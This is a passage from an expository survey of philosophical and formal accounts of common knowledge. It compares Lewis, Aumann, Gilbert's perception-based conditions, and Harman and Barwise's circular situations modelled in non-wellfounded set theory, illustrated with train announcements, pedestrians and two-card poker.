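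The derivation shows what people have reason to believe, not what they actually believe. Lewis describes his levels as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Someone who has reason to believe something will believe it if she is rational enough. For Carla to believe that Dan believes the train will not run, she also needs reason to think that Dan is rational enough to have drawn that conclusion. Each further level of belief requires more rationality, and more confidence in other people's rationality, so Lewis expected actual beliefs to stop after the first few levels.

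Cubitt and Sugden worked out the conditions under which the chain of beliefs would continue without end. Everyone would have to believe everything they have reason to believe, and A would also have to be a basis for common knowledge that everyone reasons in this faultless way. With some further assumptions about indication, the group then has common belief that x. Cubitt and Sugden acknowledge that these conditions are unrealistic and that Lewis did not intend them.

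### The levels follow from the definition

Lewis defined common knowledge as the existence of a basis, although writers often credit him with defining it as the hierarchy. He derived the hierarchy of reasons from the existence of a basis, as a theorem. So one can ask whether the converse also holds, or whether people could have reason to believe x at every level without any basis.

Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, argues that different evidence could support each level of reason to believe. An alert on her phone might give Carla reason to believe x, while a guard's word gives her reason to believe that Dan has reason to believe x. Other evidence might support the third level, and so on. Every level would then have support, but no single state of affairs would support them all. Namachivayam concludes that Lewis's definition is stricter than Lewis's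 own purposes require.

However, people with a separate reason to believe each level on the list may have no way of combining these into one reason to believe that all the levels hold. The infinite case of K3 closes the same gap for knowledge. Namachivayam therefore defines common inductive knowledge as a fixed point, the weakest proposition that entails x and that everyone has some true reason to believe whenever it holds. A Lewisian basis is sufficient but not necessary for this proposition to be true.

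Namachivayam also defines "inductive standards" exactly, by the number of times a person is willing to change her mind. Suppose a lender wants to know whether a borrower's account will, from some time on, always hold enough collateral. He cannot settle this by watching the account, because another shortfall is always possible. A stronger proposition is that the account will fall short at most twice and then stay sufficient for good. To judge this one, he can say yes after seeing enough collateral at the start, then no at each shortfall and yes at each recovery. After a third shortfall, the answer is no for good, so he changes his mind at most five times. If he can tolerate five changes, he has inductive reason to believe the stronger proposition, and therefore a basis for believing the original one.

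In this system A itself has to indicate to everyone what it indicates to the others, so there is no separate assumption that people share standards. People with different tolerances for changing their minds can therefore still have common inductive knowledge. But A has to indicate more than Lewis's three clauses require.

### A version in possible worlds

Before Cubitt and Sugden, Peter Vanderschraaf had put Lewis's account into the notation of states and knowledge operators in 1998. In the form the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, x is Lewis-common knowledge at a state w if some proposition A is true at w and, for every member i of the group,

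- **L1:** w is in K_i(A);
- **L2:** K_i(A) ⊆ K_i(K_N(A));
- **L3:** K_i(A) ⊆ K_i(x).

Vanderschraaf adds that the members must be symmetric reasoners about A. If Carla can infer from A both a proposition and that Dan knows A, then she can also infer from A that Dan knows the proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* proves by induction that L1 to L3 and this condition yield the whole hierarchy.

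The proof uses symmetric reasoning at every level, but the model doesn't need it. By L3 for Dan, K_d(A) ⊆ K_d(x). This inclusion holds at every state, so by monotonicity K_c(K_d(A)) ⊆ K_c(K_d(x)). By L2, K_c(A) ⊆ K_c(K_d(A)), and therefore K_c(A) ⊆ K_c(K_d(x)). So if Carla knows A, she also knows that Dan knows x, and this follows without any premise about shared standards.

The Danish announcement shows that Vanderschraaf's L3 includes the premise of shared standards. If Carla cannot rule out that Dan knows no Danish, the model needs a state in which he knows that the announcement took place but does not know x. L3 fails for Dan in that state, so it fails as a condition on the model, even though in the actual state he understands every word. Lewis's third clause holds in this example, where only the shared standards are missing. L3 requires both the clause and the shared standards, because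 it treats what A indicates to Dan as fixed across all states, so that Carla could not be wrong about it.

When knowledge is modeled with partitions, Vanderschraaf's version is also equivalent to Aumann's. If x is common knowledge at w in Aumann's sense, we can take A to be the cell of the meet that contains w. Conversely, L1 to L3 imply the hierarchy, which is equivalent to Aumann's condition. So if we accept this rendering of Lewis, the two accounts define the same notion in different ways.

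### Can Lewis and Aumann be reconciled?

Cubitt and Sugden reject the rendering and hold that the two accounts cannot be reconciled. In their view, Lewis offers a theory of reasoning, in which people start from A and draw conclusions from it, some of them inductive. This lets him explain where common knowledge comes from. Aumann's model contains no steps of reasoning. An agent's partition fixes everything she knows at once, without recording that she knows one thing because of another. So Cubitt and Sugden gave up possible worlds and took indication as a basic relation. In *Common reasoning in games*, they later used the same approach to model players who reason about one another's rationality, and contrasted it with Aumann's 1987 paper.

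The two accounts agree in the special case where everyone's reasons are conclusive. We can represent such reasons by replacing R_i with a knowledge operator that satisfies K1 to K3. RCI1 then becomes A ⊆ K_i(A) for every i, which is the definition of a public event. If A indicates x to everyone in every state, then everyone knows x whenever A is true. Since what is known is true, A entails x. The Lewisian basis A is therefore a public event that entails x, which is what Aumann's account requires. The station announcement falls outside this case because Carla's reasons leave room for error.

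Giacomo Sillari attempted a more general reconciliation in 2005. He kept possible worlds but dropped K1. In his account, Carla has reason to believe something when it is true in every state that her reasons leave open, and the actual state need not be one of these. Common reason to believe x then requires x to be true in every state one can reach from the actual state by repeatedly moving to a state that someone's reasons leave open, much as in Aumann's model. Sillari separates reasons from beliefs by giving each person a set of propositions she is aware of. She actually believes a proposition when she has reason to believe it and it is in this set.

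Vromen found a contradiction in Sillari's treatment of indication. Sillari says that A indicates x to Carla when she has reason to believe A and "if A then x" is in fact true. Suppose the station announces (A) that the 6.15 will not run (x), and x is true, but Carla has learned to distrust this station's announcements and leaves it open that the train is on its way. She has reason to believe A, and "if A then x" is true because x is true, so A indicates x to her by Sillari's definition. CS1, which Sillari also accepts, then implies that she has reason to believe x, although in this example she has no such reason. Vromen also showed that Sillari's proof of the hierarchy is either invalid or trivial, depending on whether his conditions have to hold in every state. *Lewis on common knowledge* (Vromen 2026) confirmed the counterexamples in the proof checker Lean.

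This defeats Sillari's definition, but not every attempt to use possible worlds. Vromen proposes that A indicates x to Carla when she has a reason to believe "if A then x". Sillari's operator R_i satisfies all the principles Vromen needs to derive the levels, so Lewis's levels also follow in possible worlds, given this definition and shared standards as a separate premise. But in a possible-worlds model this definition doesn't capture Lewis's "thereby". Anyone with reason to believe x automatically has reason to believe "if A then x", whatever A is, so the loudspeaker again indicates that Paris is in France.

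To keep "thereby", Vromen treats reasons as objects that people can combine. If s is Carla's reason to believe "if A then x", and r is her reason to believe A, then the compound s·r is a reason for her to believe x. Her reason to believe A contributes to this reason by being part of it. Vromen can then prove CS1 and CS5, which Cubitt and Sugden had to assume, but still has to assume the condition of shared standards. Each inference is simple, but the compounds grow longer at each level, which may be why people find it much harder to form beliefs at the higher levels.

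Vromen's logic also allows for conflicting reasons, which Cubitt and Sugden exclude by requiring each person's reasoning to be consistent. If the departure board shows the 6.15 as on time while the loudspeaker announces that it will not run, Carla plausibly has reason to believe each. In Vromen's logic, reasons to believe any two things combine into a reason to believe both, so she also has reason to believe that the train both will and will not run. The logic is too weak for her to infer everything else from this contradiction. Still, if she and Dan can both see the board, they have common reason to believe that the train will run and common reason to believe that it will not, so Lewis's levels alone cannot settle what they will expect of each other.

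A possible-worlds model can reproduce the levels, so "irreconcilable" is too strong a word for them. It is a fair word for Lewis's explanation of the levels, which depends on which reason is based on which.

In *Being realistic about common knowledge*, Paternotte objected that Sillari's awareness sets explain little because they only list the beliefs a person is able to form. Paternotte's own version of Lewis's account, from 2011, is formally equivalent to probabilistic common belief. Roughly, everyone gives x a high enough probability, everyone gives a high enough probability to everyone's doing so, and so on. This fits Carla, who is nearly certain about the train but can't rule out a mistake. In that respect it is closer to Lewis than Aumann's partitions are, though a probability measures only how confident she is and leaves out the basis for her confidence.

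The dispute affects whether conventions can exist on Lewis's definition. In *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* (2008), Ken Binmore uses Aumann's formalism to assess Lewis's account and concludes that almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society. If Lewis meant what Aumann meant, this is a serious objection, because driving on the right would hardly ever qualify as a convention. But Lewis's definition requires only reason to believe, not certainty. An American driver who cannot rule out that some stranger has never heard of the rule still has reason to believe that the next driver she meets will keep right, and that this driver has reason to expect the same of her.

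## Gilbert: a situation described by what each person perceives

Lewis begins with a state of affairs and works out what it gives people reason to believe. Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher who mainly studies social groups, also begins with people's circumstances, but she describes them by what each person perceives. Her Oxford thesis, *On social facts* (1978), uses a notion of "group common knowledge" that she derived from Lewis. The third chapter of her 1989 book, also called *On Social Facts*, gives a different account.

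Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, shows why a theory of groups needs the notion of common knowledge. Sue is out walking when Jack falls in beside her. Each would like to keep walking with the other, but Sue looks worried and Jack has a reputation as a recluse, so neither knows what the other wants. Gilbert argues that even if both wishes were in the open, the two would not yet be going for a walk together, because Sue would have no right to complain if Jack drew ahead. For that, each must express a willingness to pursue the walk jointly, and it must be common knowledge that both have done so. Strangers must therefore be able to have common knowledge before they form any kind of group. In a note to the essay, Gilbert calls the exact definition of common knowledge "somewhat moot".

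### Six conditions on a pavement

In *Mutual Recognition, Common Knowledge, and Joint Attention*, Gilbert (2007) describes two women who happen to walk alongside each other briefly on a pavement. They do not speak or gesture, and the faster one soon draws ahead. Call them Ruth and Tess, and let p be the proposition that they are close to each other. Gilbert holds that p is "entirely out in the open" between them.

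The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the conditions from the 1989 book. A group is in a common knowledge situation with respect to p when p is true and every member meets the six conditions in this table.

| | Each member … | On the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | is epistemically normal: her senses and her reasoning work as most people's do | Ruth and Tess can both see, hear and think normally |
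| G2 | has the concepts that the other conditions call for | Both have the everyday concepts of a person, of being next to someone and of noticing something |
| G3 | perceives the other members | Each sees the other |
| G4 | perceives that G1 and G2 hold | Each takes in that the other is an ordinary, alert adult |
| G5 | perceives that p | Each sees that they are side by side |
| G6 | perceives that all the members perceive that p | Each sees that the other has noticed this too |

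Each of the six conditions concerns an individual, so one could establish everything required by checking all six for Ruth and then all six for Tess, twelve checks in total. None of the conditions refers to an infinite series. The most complicated is G6, in which one person perceives what another perceives.

The conditions give the right result in the potato case. When Ben tactfully hides what he has seen, he and Ann both perceive the potato, and each perceives the other. But Ann does not perceive that Ben has noticed it, so G6 fails for her.

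Some of Gilbert's wording is loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the separate requirement that p be true looks redundant, since nobody can perceive that p unless p is true. Its *Notes to Common Knowledge* add that Gilbert does not explain what counts as epistemic normality. Gilbert also stretches the word "perceives" in G4. Ruth can see a woman steer around a lamp post, but she infers or assumes, rather than sees, that the woman has the concept of noticing. G4 plays much the same role as shared standards in Lewis's account, because it entitles Ruth to assume that Tess interprets the scene roughly as she does.

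Gilbert thinks people can have common knowledge without communicating, and that communication adds something further. She recalls sitting in a library in Merton Street when a man took the seat opposite. She took it to be common knowledge at once that they were sitting at the same table. Later she caught his eye, and they nodded and smiled. Gilbert calls this mutual recognition and explains it as a joint commitment to recognise, as a single body, that the two of them are there. By her account, the quarrel in Heal's restaurant scene could already be common knowledge when both diners hear it, and the grimace would then add mutual recognition. Someone who uses that scene to decide what "in the open" means could therefore mistake the effect of the grimace for an effect of common knowledge.

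### The smooth-reasoner counterparts

The six conditions describe an ordinary encounter. To derive the hierarchy from them, Gilbert imagines that each person has a smooth-reasoner counterpart, who has no limits of time, memory or reasoning ability and draws every logical conclusion from everything the person knows. Ruth′ and Tess′ are the two women's counterparts.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the counterparts are in a parallel situation when three conditions hold. Each counterpart can perceive whatever the corresponding actual person can perceive. G2 to G6 hold among the counterparts as they do among the actual people. Each counterpart also perceives that all the others are smooth reasoners. According to the encyclopedia, it follows immediately from this definition that the counterparts have every finite level of mutual knowledge.

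The first two levels do follow. G5 gives level 1, because perceiving that p is a way of knowing it. By G6, Ruth′ perceives that Tess′ perceives that p, so she concludes that Tess′ knows it. Tess′ reasons the same way about Ruth′, which gives level 2.

At level 3, Ruth′ has to know that Tess′ knows that Ruth′ knows p. Tess′ knows that Ruth′ knows p, because Tess′ meets G6. But none of the conditions requires Ruth′ to perceive that Tess′ meets G6.

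The gap is real. Suppose Ruth and Tess are passing a row of shop windows. Tess glances at Ruth, who sees the glance reflected in the glass. A moment later Ruth glances at Tess, who sees that reflected too. Neither realises that the other caught her looking. Each perceives that they are side by side and that the other has noticed this, so all six conditions hold, as does level 2. But level 3 fails, because Ruth does not know that Tess knows that Ruth has noticed.

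The counterparts see the same reflections and learn nothing more from them. Ruth′ doesn't know that Tess′ saw her glance, and she cannot work it out by reasoning. The clause that each counterpart perceives the others to be smooth reasoners doesn't help, because it has the same weakness. It can hold without Ruth′ knowing that Tess′ knows that Ruth′ is a smooth reasoner.

The derivation needs another assumption, and the simplest is that the counterparts know what situation they are in. Let S be the proposition that they are in the parallel situation, and suppose that whenever S is true, each of them knows S:

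S ⊆ K_i(S), for each counterpart i.

S is then a public event that entails p, so it entails level 3 and every other finite level, by the same argument as in Aumann's model.

Gilbert argues that the counterparts also reach every level beyond the finite ones. With the added assumption, the argument takes one more step. Since S entails each finite level, it entails all of them together, so anyone who knows S and draws every conclusion from it knows that the whole hierarchy holds. This knowledge is stage ω+1, and the same reasoning applies to all later ordinals.

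The added assumption is reasonable on an ordinary pavement, because neither woman is hiding her glances or relying on reflections, and each can see that the other is in a position to see her looking. But the six conditions, as the encyclopedia lists them, cover only what each person perceives about p and about the others. The assumption adds what each person knows about the situation as a whole. With it, the situation includes everyone's knowledge of that situation, as Harman proposed in 1977.

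### Openness and the final definition

A proposition is open* to a group when the members' counterparts have mutual knowledge of it at every level, finite or infinite. The asterisk marks this as a technical term. Gilbert then defines common knowledge with two clauses:

1. p is open* to the members of the group;
2. each member knows that p is open* to them.

The levels in the first clause belong to the counterparts. The second clause is about what the actual people know about the openness of p. Gilbert similarly requires each of the women on the pavement to realise that their being close together is out in the open. Ruth needs only "a sense" of this openness and need not have put it into words. If someone explained it to her in Gilbert's terms, her experience would justify her in agreeing.

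So the only thing Ruth has to know about the infinitely many levels is that reasoners without limits would reach them all. This makes the definition much easier for people to satisfy than the hierarchy. It also leaves open how much of the hierarchy is true of Ruth and Tess.

The definition guarantees the first two levels, as long as Ruth and Tess draw some very simple conclusions from what they perceive, but it guarantees little beyond that. It requires Ruth and Tess each to know that p is open*, but it does not require Ruth to know that Tess knows it. So Gilbert's definition, unlike Aumann's, does not ensure that people who have common knowledge also have common knowledge that they have it.

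### Does Ruth know what her counterpart concludes?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gilbert's common knowledge implies the hierarchy only if a person knows every proposition that her counterpart reasons through, and that Gilbert does not explicitly endorse this.

There is good reason not to attribute the counterpart's knowledge to Ruth herself. She can know that her counterpart would reach level 6 without being able to follow who knows what about whom at that level, just as someone can know that a telephone directory lists every number in the town without knowing the numbers. The memory experiments Lederman cites suggest that she would lose track.

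According to the encyclopedia, Gilbert holds that a person knows something when it is true and she either perceives it or can infer it from other things she knows, "given sufficient inferential capacity". This does not settle the matter, because the quoted phrase can be read in two ways. If it means the capacity Ruth actually has, her knowledge stops after a few levels. If it means whatever capacity the inference requires, Ruth already knows everything that Ruth′ knows, and Gilbert does not need counterparts.

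Even if Ruth knew everything her counterpart concludes, the hierarchy would not yet hold between her and Tess. Ruth′ reasons about Tess′, who never gets lost in the reasoning. Her conclusion at level 6 is about what Tess′ knows, and it may be false of Tess. The conclusions would apply to the actual women only if Tess, too, knew what her counterpart knows, Ruth knew this about Tess, and so on up the levels.

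According to the encyclopedia, Gilbert replies that Lewis and Aumann are committed to something similar. This is clearly right about Aumann, because monotonicity makes his agents smooth reasoners. In effect, Gilbert takes an idealisation that Aumann builds into his agents and assigns it to separate, imaginary people. This usefully shows where the idealisation comes in.

The reply is less convincing about Lewis. His levels are reasons to believe, so he would need faultless reasoners only if he claimed that actual beliefs also continue through infinitely many levels.

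Another advantage of her account, according to Gilbert, is that people do not have to reason through an infinite hierarchy, because their counterparts do it for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Lewis's and Aumann's accounts have the same advantage. If Gilbert's account is distinctive on this point, it is because its second clause describes a state of mind that ordinary people could plausibly be in.

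### What ideal reasoners have to do with ordinary people

Lederman credits Gilbert with coming closest to stating a thesis that nearly every theorist of public information accepts. In the *Uncommon Knowledge* version, if some people have public information that they are ideal reasoners, then whatever else is public between them is also common knowledge. The thesis doesn't cover how far ordinary people's reasoning gets. It also starts from a stronger condition than the encyclopedia's clause about smooth reasoners, because it requires people's perfect reasoning to be public between them, while the clause requires only that each counterpart perceive that the others reason perfectly.

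Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, accepts that ideally rational people have common knowledge but denies that they are merely simplified versions of us. They need not have unlimited memory or see every consequence of what they believe, but they are not ignorant of one another's minds. Gilbert's counterparts, by contrast, have unlimited powers of reasoning but learn about one another only by perceiving what the actual people perceive. In front of the shop windows, Ruth′ needs the ability to know another person's mind that Sbardolini's people have.

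Sbardolini also holds that theories about ideally rational people do not predict what ordinary people will do. If the same is true of theories about smooth reasoners, the fact that p is open* does not by itself explain anything Ruth does. Suppose she moves to the right to let Tess pass, expecting Tess to keep left. Her expectation is about Tess, and what Tess′ would conclude matters only if Tess acts as if she had concluded it too. Any explanation of what Ruth and Tess do therefore has to rely on what they themselves perceive and on their sense that the matter is in the open.

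Gilbert's 2007 explanation of openness doesn't mention counterparts. She called it a sketch and referred readers to the book for more detail. Ruth and Tess each have enough evidence to be sure that they are close together. Each also has enough evidence to be sure that they both have this evidence, "and so on, without limit". Neither woman has to contemplate all these propositions, but each could infer any one of them, given the principles of reasoning she accepts.

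This version is very close to Lewis's. The infinite series now consists of things that the actual women's evidence supports, and the phrase about principles of reasoning resembles Lewis's reference to a person's inductive standards. This version also avoids the question of whether Ruth knows what Ruth′ knows. But it does not explain why the evidence continues past level 2, when the women in front of the shop windows have evidence only up to that level. Lewis derives the later levels from a basis and shared standards, and Gilbert would need something similar.

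Gilbert and Lewis still differ over mistakes, because Gilbert requires p to be true. If the station announcer misread the timetable, Carla and Dan have no common knowledge in her sense that the 6.15 will not run, although all of Lewis's levels hold. Even when the announcement is correct, they perceive only the announcement and cannot perceive that a train will fail to run later. A smooth reasoner who draws only logical conclusions cannot infer this from the announcement, because announcements are sometimes wrong. The six conditions fit facts that people can see or hear for themselves, such as a quarrel at the next table or a stranger walking alongside.

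The table compares Gilbert's 1989 account with those of Lewis and Aumann.

| | What the account takes as basic | Who satisfies the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | What normal people perceive, including one another's perceiving | The smooth-reasoner counterparts. The actual people know only that such reasoners would satisfy it |
| Lewis | What a state of affairs gives each person reason to believe | The actual people, but as a hierarchy of reasons to believe, not of beliefs |
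| Aumann | Which states each agent can tell apart | The agents in the model, who know everything that follows from what they know |

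## Harman and Barwise: a situation that includes everyone's knowledge of it

Margaret Gilbert's six conditions lead to the higher levels of mutual knowledge only if people also know what situation they are in. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had built that knowledge into the definition of common knowledge in 1977, in a review of a book by Jonathan Bennett.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with the example of a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's white silk gown and then says, "I'm sorry. It was my fault." The guest already knew whose fault it was, and the waiter could tell from her glare that she knew. After the apology, they are in a setting where both have heard him say it and both know they are in this setting. A full description of the setting therefore has to mention the setting itself. Harman accepts this circularity and uses it to define common knowledge.

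Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, condense his definition into one line. Two people, say Alma and Boris, have common knowledge that p when this statement is true:

q: Alma and Boris know that p and that q.

Clark and Marshall compare this to two people looking at a newspaper photograph of the mayor falsifying the city's accounts. A second picture next to it shows them looking at both pictures. The second picture therefore contains a small copy of itself, which contains a smaller copy, and so on.

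Since both know q whenever it is true, q is a public event that entails p, and every level of knowledge follows as it did in Aumann's model. But the line does not determine when q is true. In the notation of states, it is the earlier fixed-point equation, X = K_N(p ∩ X). The empty set also solves this equation, so one can consistently hold that q is false however public the apology was.

Clark and Marshall also give a version with two statements, r and r′, where r says that Alma knows that p and that r′, and r′ says that Boris knows that p and that r. They like this version because it does not assume that someone who knows that she knows p also knows p. That assumption may be safe for knowledge but is less obviously safe for belief.

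The logician Jon Barwise made Harman's idea precise in *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988), where he calls this kind of definition the best analysis of the everyday notion. In his model, people know situations rather than statements. Lismont (1994), in *Common Knowledge: Relating anti-founded situation semantics to modal logic neighbourhood semantics*, states Barwise's definition in one circular sentence: a situation in which some facts are common knowledge is one in which each person knows both those facts and the situation itself.

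### Sets that contain themselves

Barwise treats a situation as a set of items of information. One such item might be that Alma knows the situation t, written (K, a, t), where K stands for "knows" and a for Alma. If t is a situation of Harman's kind, this item belongs to t, and t is also a component of the item.

Set theory builds lists out of sets. The pair (x, y) is the set {{x}, {x, y}}, and the list (x, y, z) is the pair (x, (y, z)). With ∈ for "is a member of", this gives a chain that starts at t and returns to it:

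t ∈ {a, t} ∈ (a, t) ∈ {K, (a, t)} ∈ (K, a, t) ∈ t.

Ordinary set theory rules out such a chain. Its Foundation Axiom forbids any endless descent from a set to one of its members, then to a member of that member, and so on. Going round the circle from t would be such a descent. Pakkan and Akman (1996) explain in *HYPERSOLVER* that the axiom reflects a picture of sets as formed in stages, each from things that already exist. On that picture, t would have to exist before anyone could form it. They report that Barwise and John Perry first built their theory of situations on ordinary sets, ran into trouble with circular situations, and changed to a different set theory.

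The axiom also rules out simpler objects, such as the endless stream of zeros in the dialogue by van Ditmarsch and colleagues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008) points out that if the stream is a pair made up of 0 and the stream itself, it does not exist in ordinary set theory. Mathematicians can replace it with the function that assigns 0 to every natural number. This function carries the same information, but it describes the stream entry by entry, much as the hierarchy describes common knowledge level by level.

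Deleting the Foundation Axiom would not be enough, because the remaining axioms would not determine when two circular sets are equal. Sets are normally equal when they have the same members. But if x = {1, x} and y = {1, y}, this test yields only that x and y are equal if and only if x and y are equal.

The mathematician Peter Aczel therefore replaced the axiom with one that Marco Forti and Furio Honsell had first formulated in 1983. One can draw a set as a graph, with points for sets and arrows from each set to its members. Aczel's anti-foundation axiom states that every such graph, with or without loops, is a picture of exactly one set. A single point with an arrow to itself is a picture of the set Ω = {Ω}, whose only member is itself. The sets x and y above have the same graph, so they are the same set.

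The Solution Lemma, which follows from this axiom, states the same thing for equations. Suppose there is one equation for each unknown, with the unknown on the left and a set on the right that may contain any of the unknowns, at any depth. Then the equations have exactly one solution. By contrast, a circular equation about numbers may have one solution, like x = ½x + 1, or none, like x = x + 1.

The lemma applies only to equations whose right-hand side is a set with the unknowns placed somewhere inside it. Pakkan and Akman give an example without this form, an equation that makes x the set of all its own subsets. This equation has no solution under any of these axioms, because Georg Cantor proved that no set can contain all its own subsets as members.

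### Infons, situations and satisfaction

Lismont sets out Barwise's model for a group of agents and a collection of objects, such as playing cards. An infon is a single item of information, and there are two kinds:

- **Basic infons:** (H, a, c) means that agent a has card c.
- **Knowledge infons:** (K, a, s) means that agent a knows the situation s.

A situation is any set of infons. The definitions of "situation" and "infon" depend on each other, since knowledge infons contain situations and situations contain infons. Barwise takes the largest collection that satisfies both definitions. The smallest would contain only infons built up in stages from basic ones, so it would leave out the circular infons that the model is meant to represent.

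In the 1988 paper Barwise considers only positive facts without "or", so there is no infon for Alma's not having a card, or for her having either the ace or the king. The model also doesn't distinguish knowledge from belief. Lismont reads (K, a, s) as "a sees, knows or believes the situation s", and a situation may contain this infon without containing the facts in s. A modeller who wants K1, the condition that people know only truths, has to add it. Excluding a situation in which two players both hold the only ace of spades also requires an added condition.

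It remains to say when an infon holds in a situation. Lismont writes s ⊨ θ, which one can read as "s supports θ", and the relation has two clauses:

- s supports (H, a, c) when this infon is a member of s.
- s supports (K, a, s₀) when s has a member (K, a, s₁) such that s₁ supports every infon in s₀.

The second clause requires one situation to do all the work. Suppose Alma holds the ace of spades and the ace of hearts, and consider the situation

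{(K, a, {she has the ace of spades}), (K, a, {she has the ace of hearts})}.

The situation supports Alma's knowing that she has the ace of spades and her knowing that she has the ace of hearts. But she knows a body of facts only if one of the situations she knows supports all of it, and none of them includes both cards. So the situation does not support her knowing that she has both aces, which she would need to know to realise she has a pair. In the earlier model, K3, the condition on conjunctions, guaranteed that anyone who knew each of two facts also knew them together.

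Lismont proves that monotonicity does hold in Barwise's model. If every situation that supports one infon also supports another, then anyone who knows the first knows the second, because the situation that supports the first for her also supports the second. Monotonicity idealises people less here than in Aumann's model, because the infons entail little. For example, the infon that Boris has the ace of spades does not entail that he has an ace. Lismont notes that one would have to add infons for having an ace and restrict the situations accordingly to get that inference.

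The two clauses do not fully determine the relation when infons are circular. If (K, a, t) is in t, then whether t supports it depends on whether t supports everything in t, including (K, a, t) itself. Barwise takes the largest relation that respects the clauses, so an infon in a circle holds unless something in the circle fails. Under the smallest relation, it would hold only if one could establish it in steps from basic infons. That is impossible here, so nothing would ever be common knowledge. The choice between the greatest fixed point and the empty set therefore also arises in the definition of "supports".

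Every situation supports its own members, which makes the relation easy to use. For basic infons, this follows from the first clause. For a member (K, a, s₀), one can take s₁ to be s₀, and the second clause then requires only that s₀ support its own members. The relation "has as a member" therefore satisfies both clauses, so the largest such relation includes it.

### An ace on the table

Alma (a) has the ace of spades face up in front of her, where she and Boris (b) can both see it. Write f for the basic infon that she has this card, and let s₀ = {f}. The shared situation is

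s_c = {(K, a, s_c ∪ s₀), (K, b, s_c ∪ s₀)},

where ∪ joins two sets into one. It consists of two infons, one for each player, and what each player knows is the ace together with the shared situation itself. Write t for s_c ∪ s₀. Then

t = {f, (K, a, t), (K, b, t)}.

This equation has the form the Solution Lemma requires, so exactly one such t exists, and therefore exactly one s_c. In Barwise's model, the facts in s₀ are common knowledge in a situation s when s supports both infons in s_c.

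Unrolling t means replacing the t inside each knowledge infon with t's description, and repeating this for a chosen number of rounds. Lismont calls the resulting infons approximations. None of them is circular, so they all exist in ordinary set theory.

| Level | Infon | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ = (K, a, {f}) | Alma knows that she has the ace |
| 1 | b₁ = (K, b, {f}) | Boris knows that Alma has the ace |
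| 2 | a₂ = (K, a, {f, a₁, b₁}) | Alma knows that she has the ace and that they both know this |
| 2 | b₂ = (K, b, {f, a₁, b₁}) | Boris knows that Alma has the ace and that they both know this |
| 3 | a₃ = (K, a, {f, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂}) | Alma also knows that a₂ and b₂ hold, so she knows that Boris knows that she knows she has the ace |
| 3 | b₃ = (K, b, {f, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂}) | Boris also knows that a₂ and b₂ hold, so he knows that Alma knows that he knows she has the ace |

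The situation t supports every infon in the table. It supports f because f is one of its members. Since (K, a, t) is also a member, Alma knows a situation that supports f, so t supports a₁. It supports b₁ for the same reason. Alma therefore knows a situation that supports f, a₁ and b₁, so t supports a₂. The same argument applies to a₃, and at every level the situation Alma knows is t.

The uniqueness in the Solution Lemma matters here too. Suppose someone proposes a longer circle, in which the players know a situation v, and in v they know a different situation u, and in u they know v:

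u = {f, (K, a, v), (K, b, v)}
v = {f, (K, a, u), (K, b, u)}

Setting both u and v equal to t solves these equations. By the lemma, they have only one solution, so u and v are both t. The longer circle therefore describes the same kind of openness between the players as t does.

Barwise's own example is two-card stud poker. As he explains the rules, each player first gets a card that only he may see, then, after a round of betting, a second card face up. A pair beats any hand without one, and if no one has a pair, an ace wins. The game suits the model because each player has one card that only he can see and one that everyone can see.

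Suppose that Alma's face-up ace of spades goes with a hidden ace of hearts, and that Boris has a nine showing and a hidden king. The facts to share, s₀, are now the ace of spades and the nine, and t is again s_c ∪ s₀. Alma knows more than t, because she has looked at her hidden card. Let t_a be t with the ace of hearts added, and let t_b be t with Boris's king added. The whole hand is then the situation

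h = {the four cards, (K, a, t_a), (K, b, t_b)}.

Neither member of s_c is a member of h, because no infon in h has t itself as what a player knows. But h supports both, because Alma knows t_a, which contains and therefore supports all of t, and the same is true of Boris and t_b. So the ace of spades and the nine are common knowledge. The ace of hearts is not, because Boris knows only t_b, which does not contain it. Alma also knows that she has a pair, because t_a contains both of her aces. Boris cannot know this, because he can see only one ace.

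But Alma does not yet know that she knows her hidden card. The only fact about her own knowledge in t_a is (K, a, t), and t does not include the hidden card. Adding (K, a, t_a) to t_a gives her this knowledge and creates another circle, which the Solution Lemma also covers.

Barwise allows s₀ to contain only basic infons such as these. Lismont extends the definition to any s₀ that is not itself circular, so it can also be common knowledge that Alma has seen Boris's king.

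### Two people and no list

The shared situation in the first card example has two members, each about what one person knows. With ten players it would have ten members. Its description doesn't use levels or any notion of what the group knows. Anyone who understands "Alma knows this situation" and "Boris knows this situation" can understand the whole description, provided that "this situation" can refer to the situation being described.

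Gilbert's six conditions were also about individuals, but they fell short at level 3 when Ruth and Tess saw each other's glances only in the shop windows. Write p for their being side by side, and r₁ and t₁ for Ruth's and Tess's knowing it. What each of them knows is {p, r₁, t₁}, and their situation is

{p, (K, Ruth, {p, r₁, t₁}), (K, Tess, {p, r₁, t₁})}.

This supports level 2. For level 3, the situation that Ruth knows would have to support Tess's knowing that Ruth knows p. But according to r₁ and t₁, each woman knows only p. With another glance and another reflection added, the description would support level 3 but not level 4. The shared situation supports every level, because what each person knows is the whole situation.

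Pakkan and Akman apply the same construction to a puzzle they call the Conway paradox, which is in effect the muddy children with two players who each hold an ace and see only their own cards. The announcement is that at least one of them has an ace. Once the first player says that he does not know about the other, the second can work out that the first has one. Pakkan and Akman treat the announced fact as a member of a situation s and write

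x = {(K, P₁, y), (K, P₂, y)}
y = s ∪ {(K, P₁, y), (K, P₂, y)}.

Here x corresponds to s_c and y to t. The second equation repeats the two knowledge infons instead of using s ∪ x so that it stays in the form the Solution Lemma covers.

The solution describes the state that the announcement produces, but not what the players then infer. The second player reasons from the fact that the first does not know something, and from a fact of the form "you or I have an ace". The infons of Barwise's 1988 model cannot express either fact. Pakkan and Akman allow negative infons and treat the "or" fact as one more item, but a list of items does not include the rule for inferring "I have an ace" from "one of us has an ace" and "you don't". Aumann's model is better suited to deductions of this kind.

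### Is the circle vicious?

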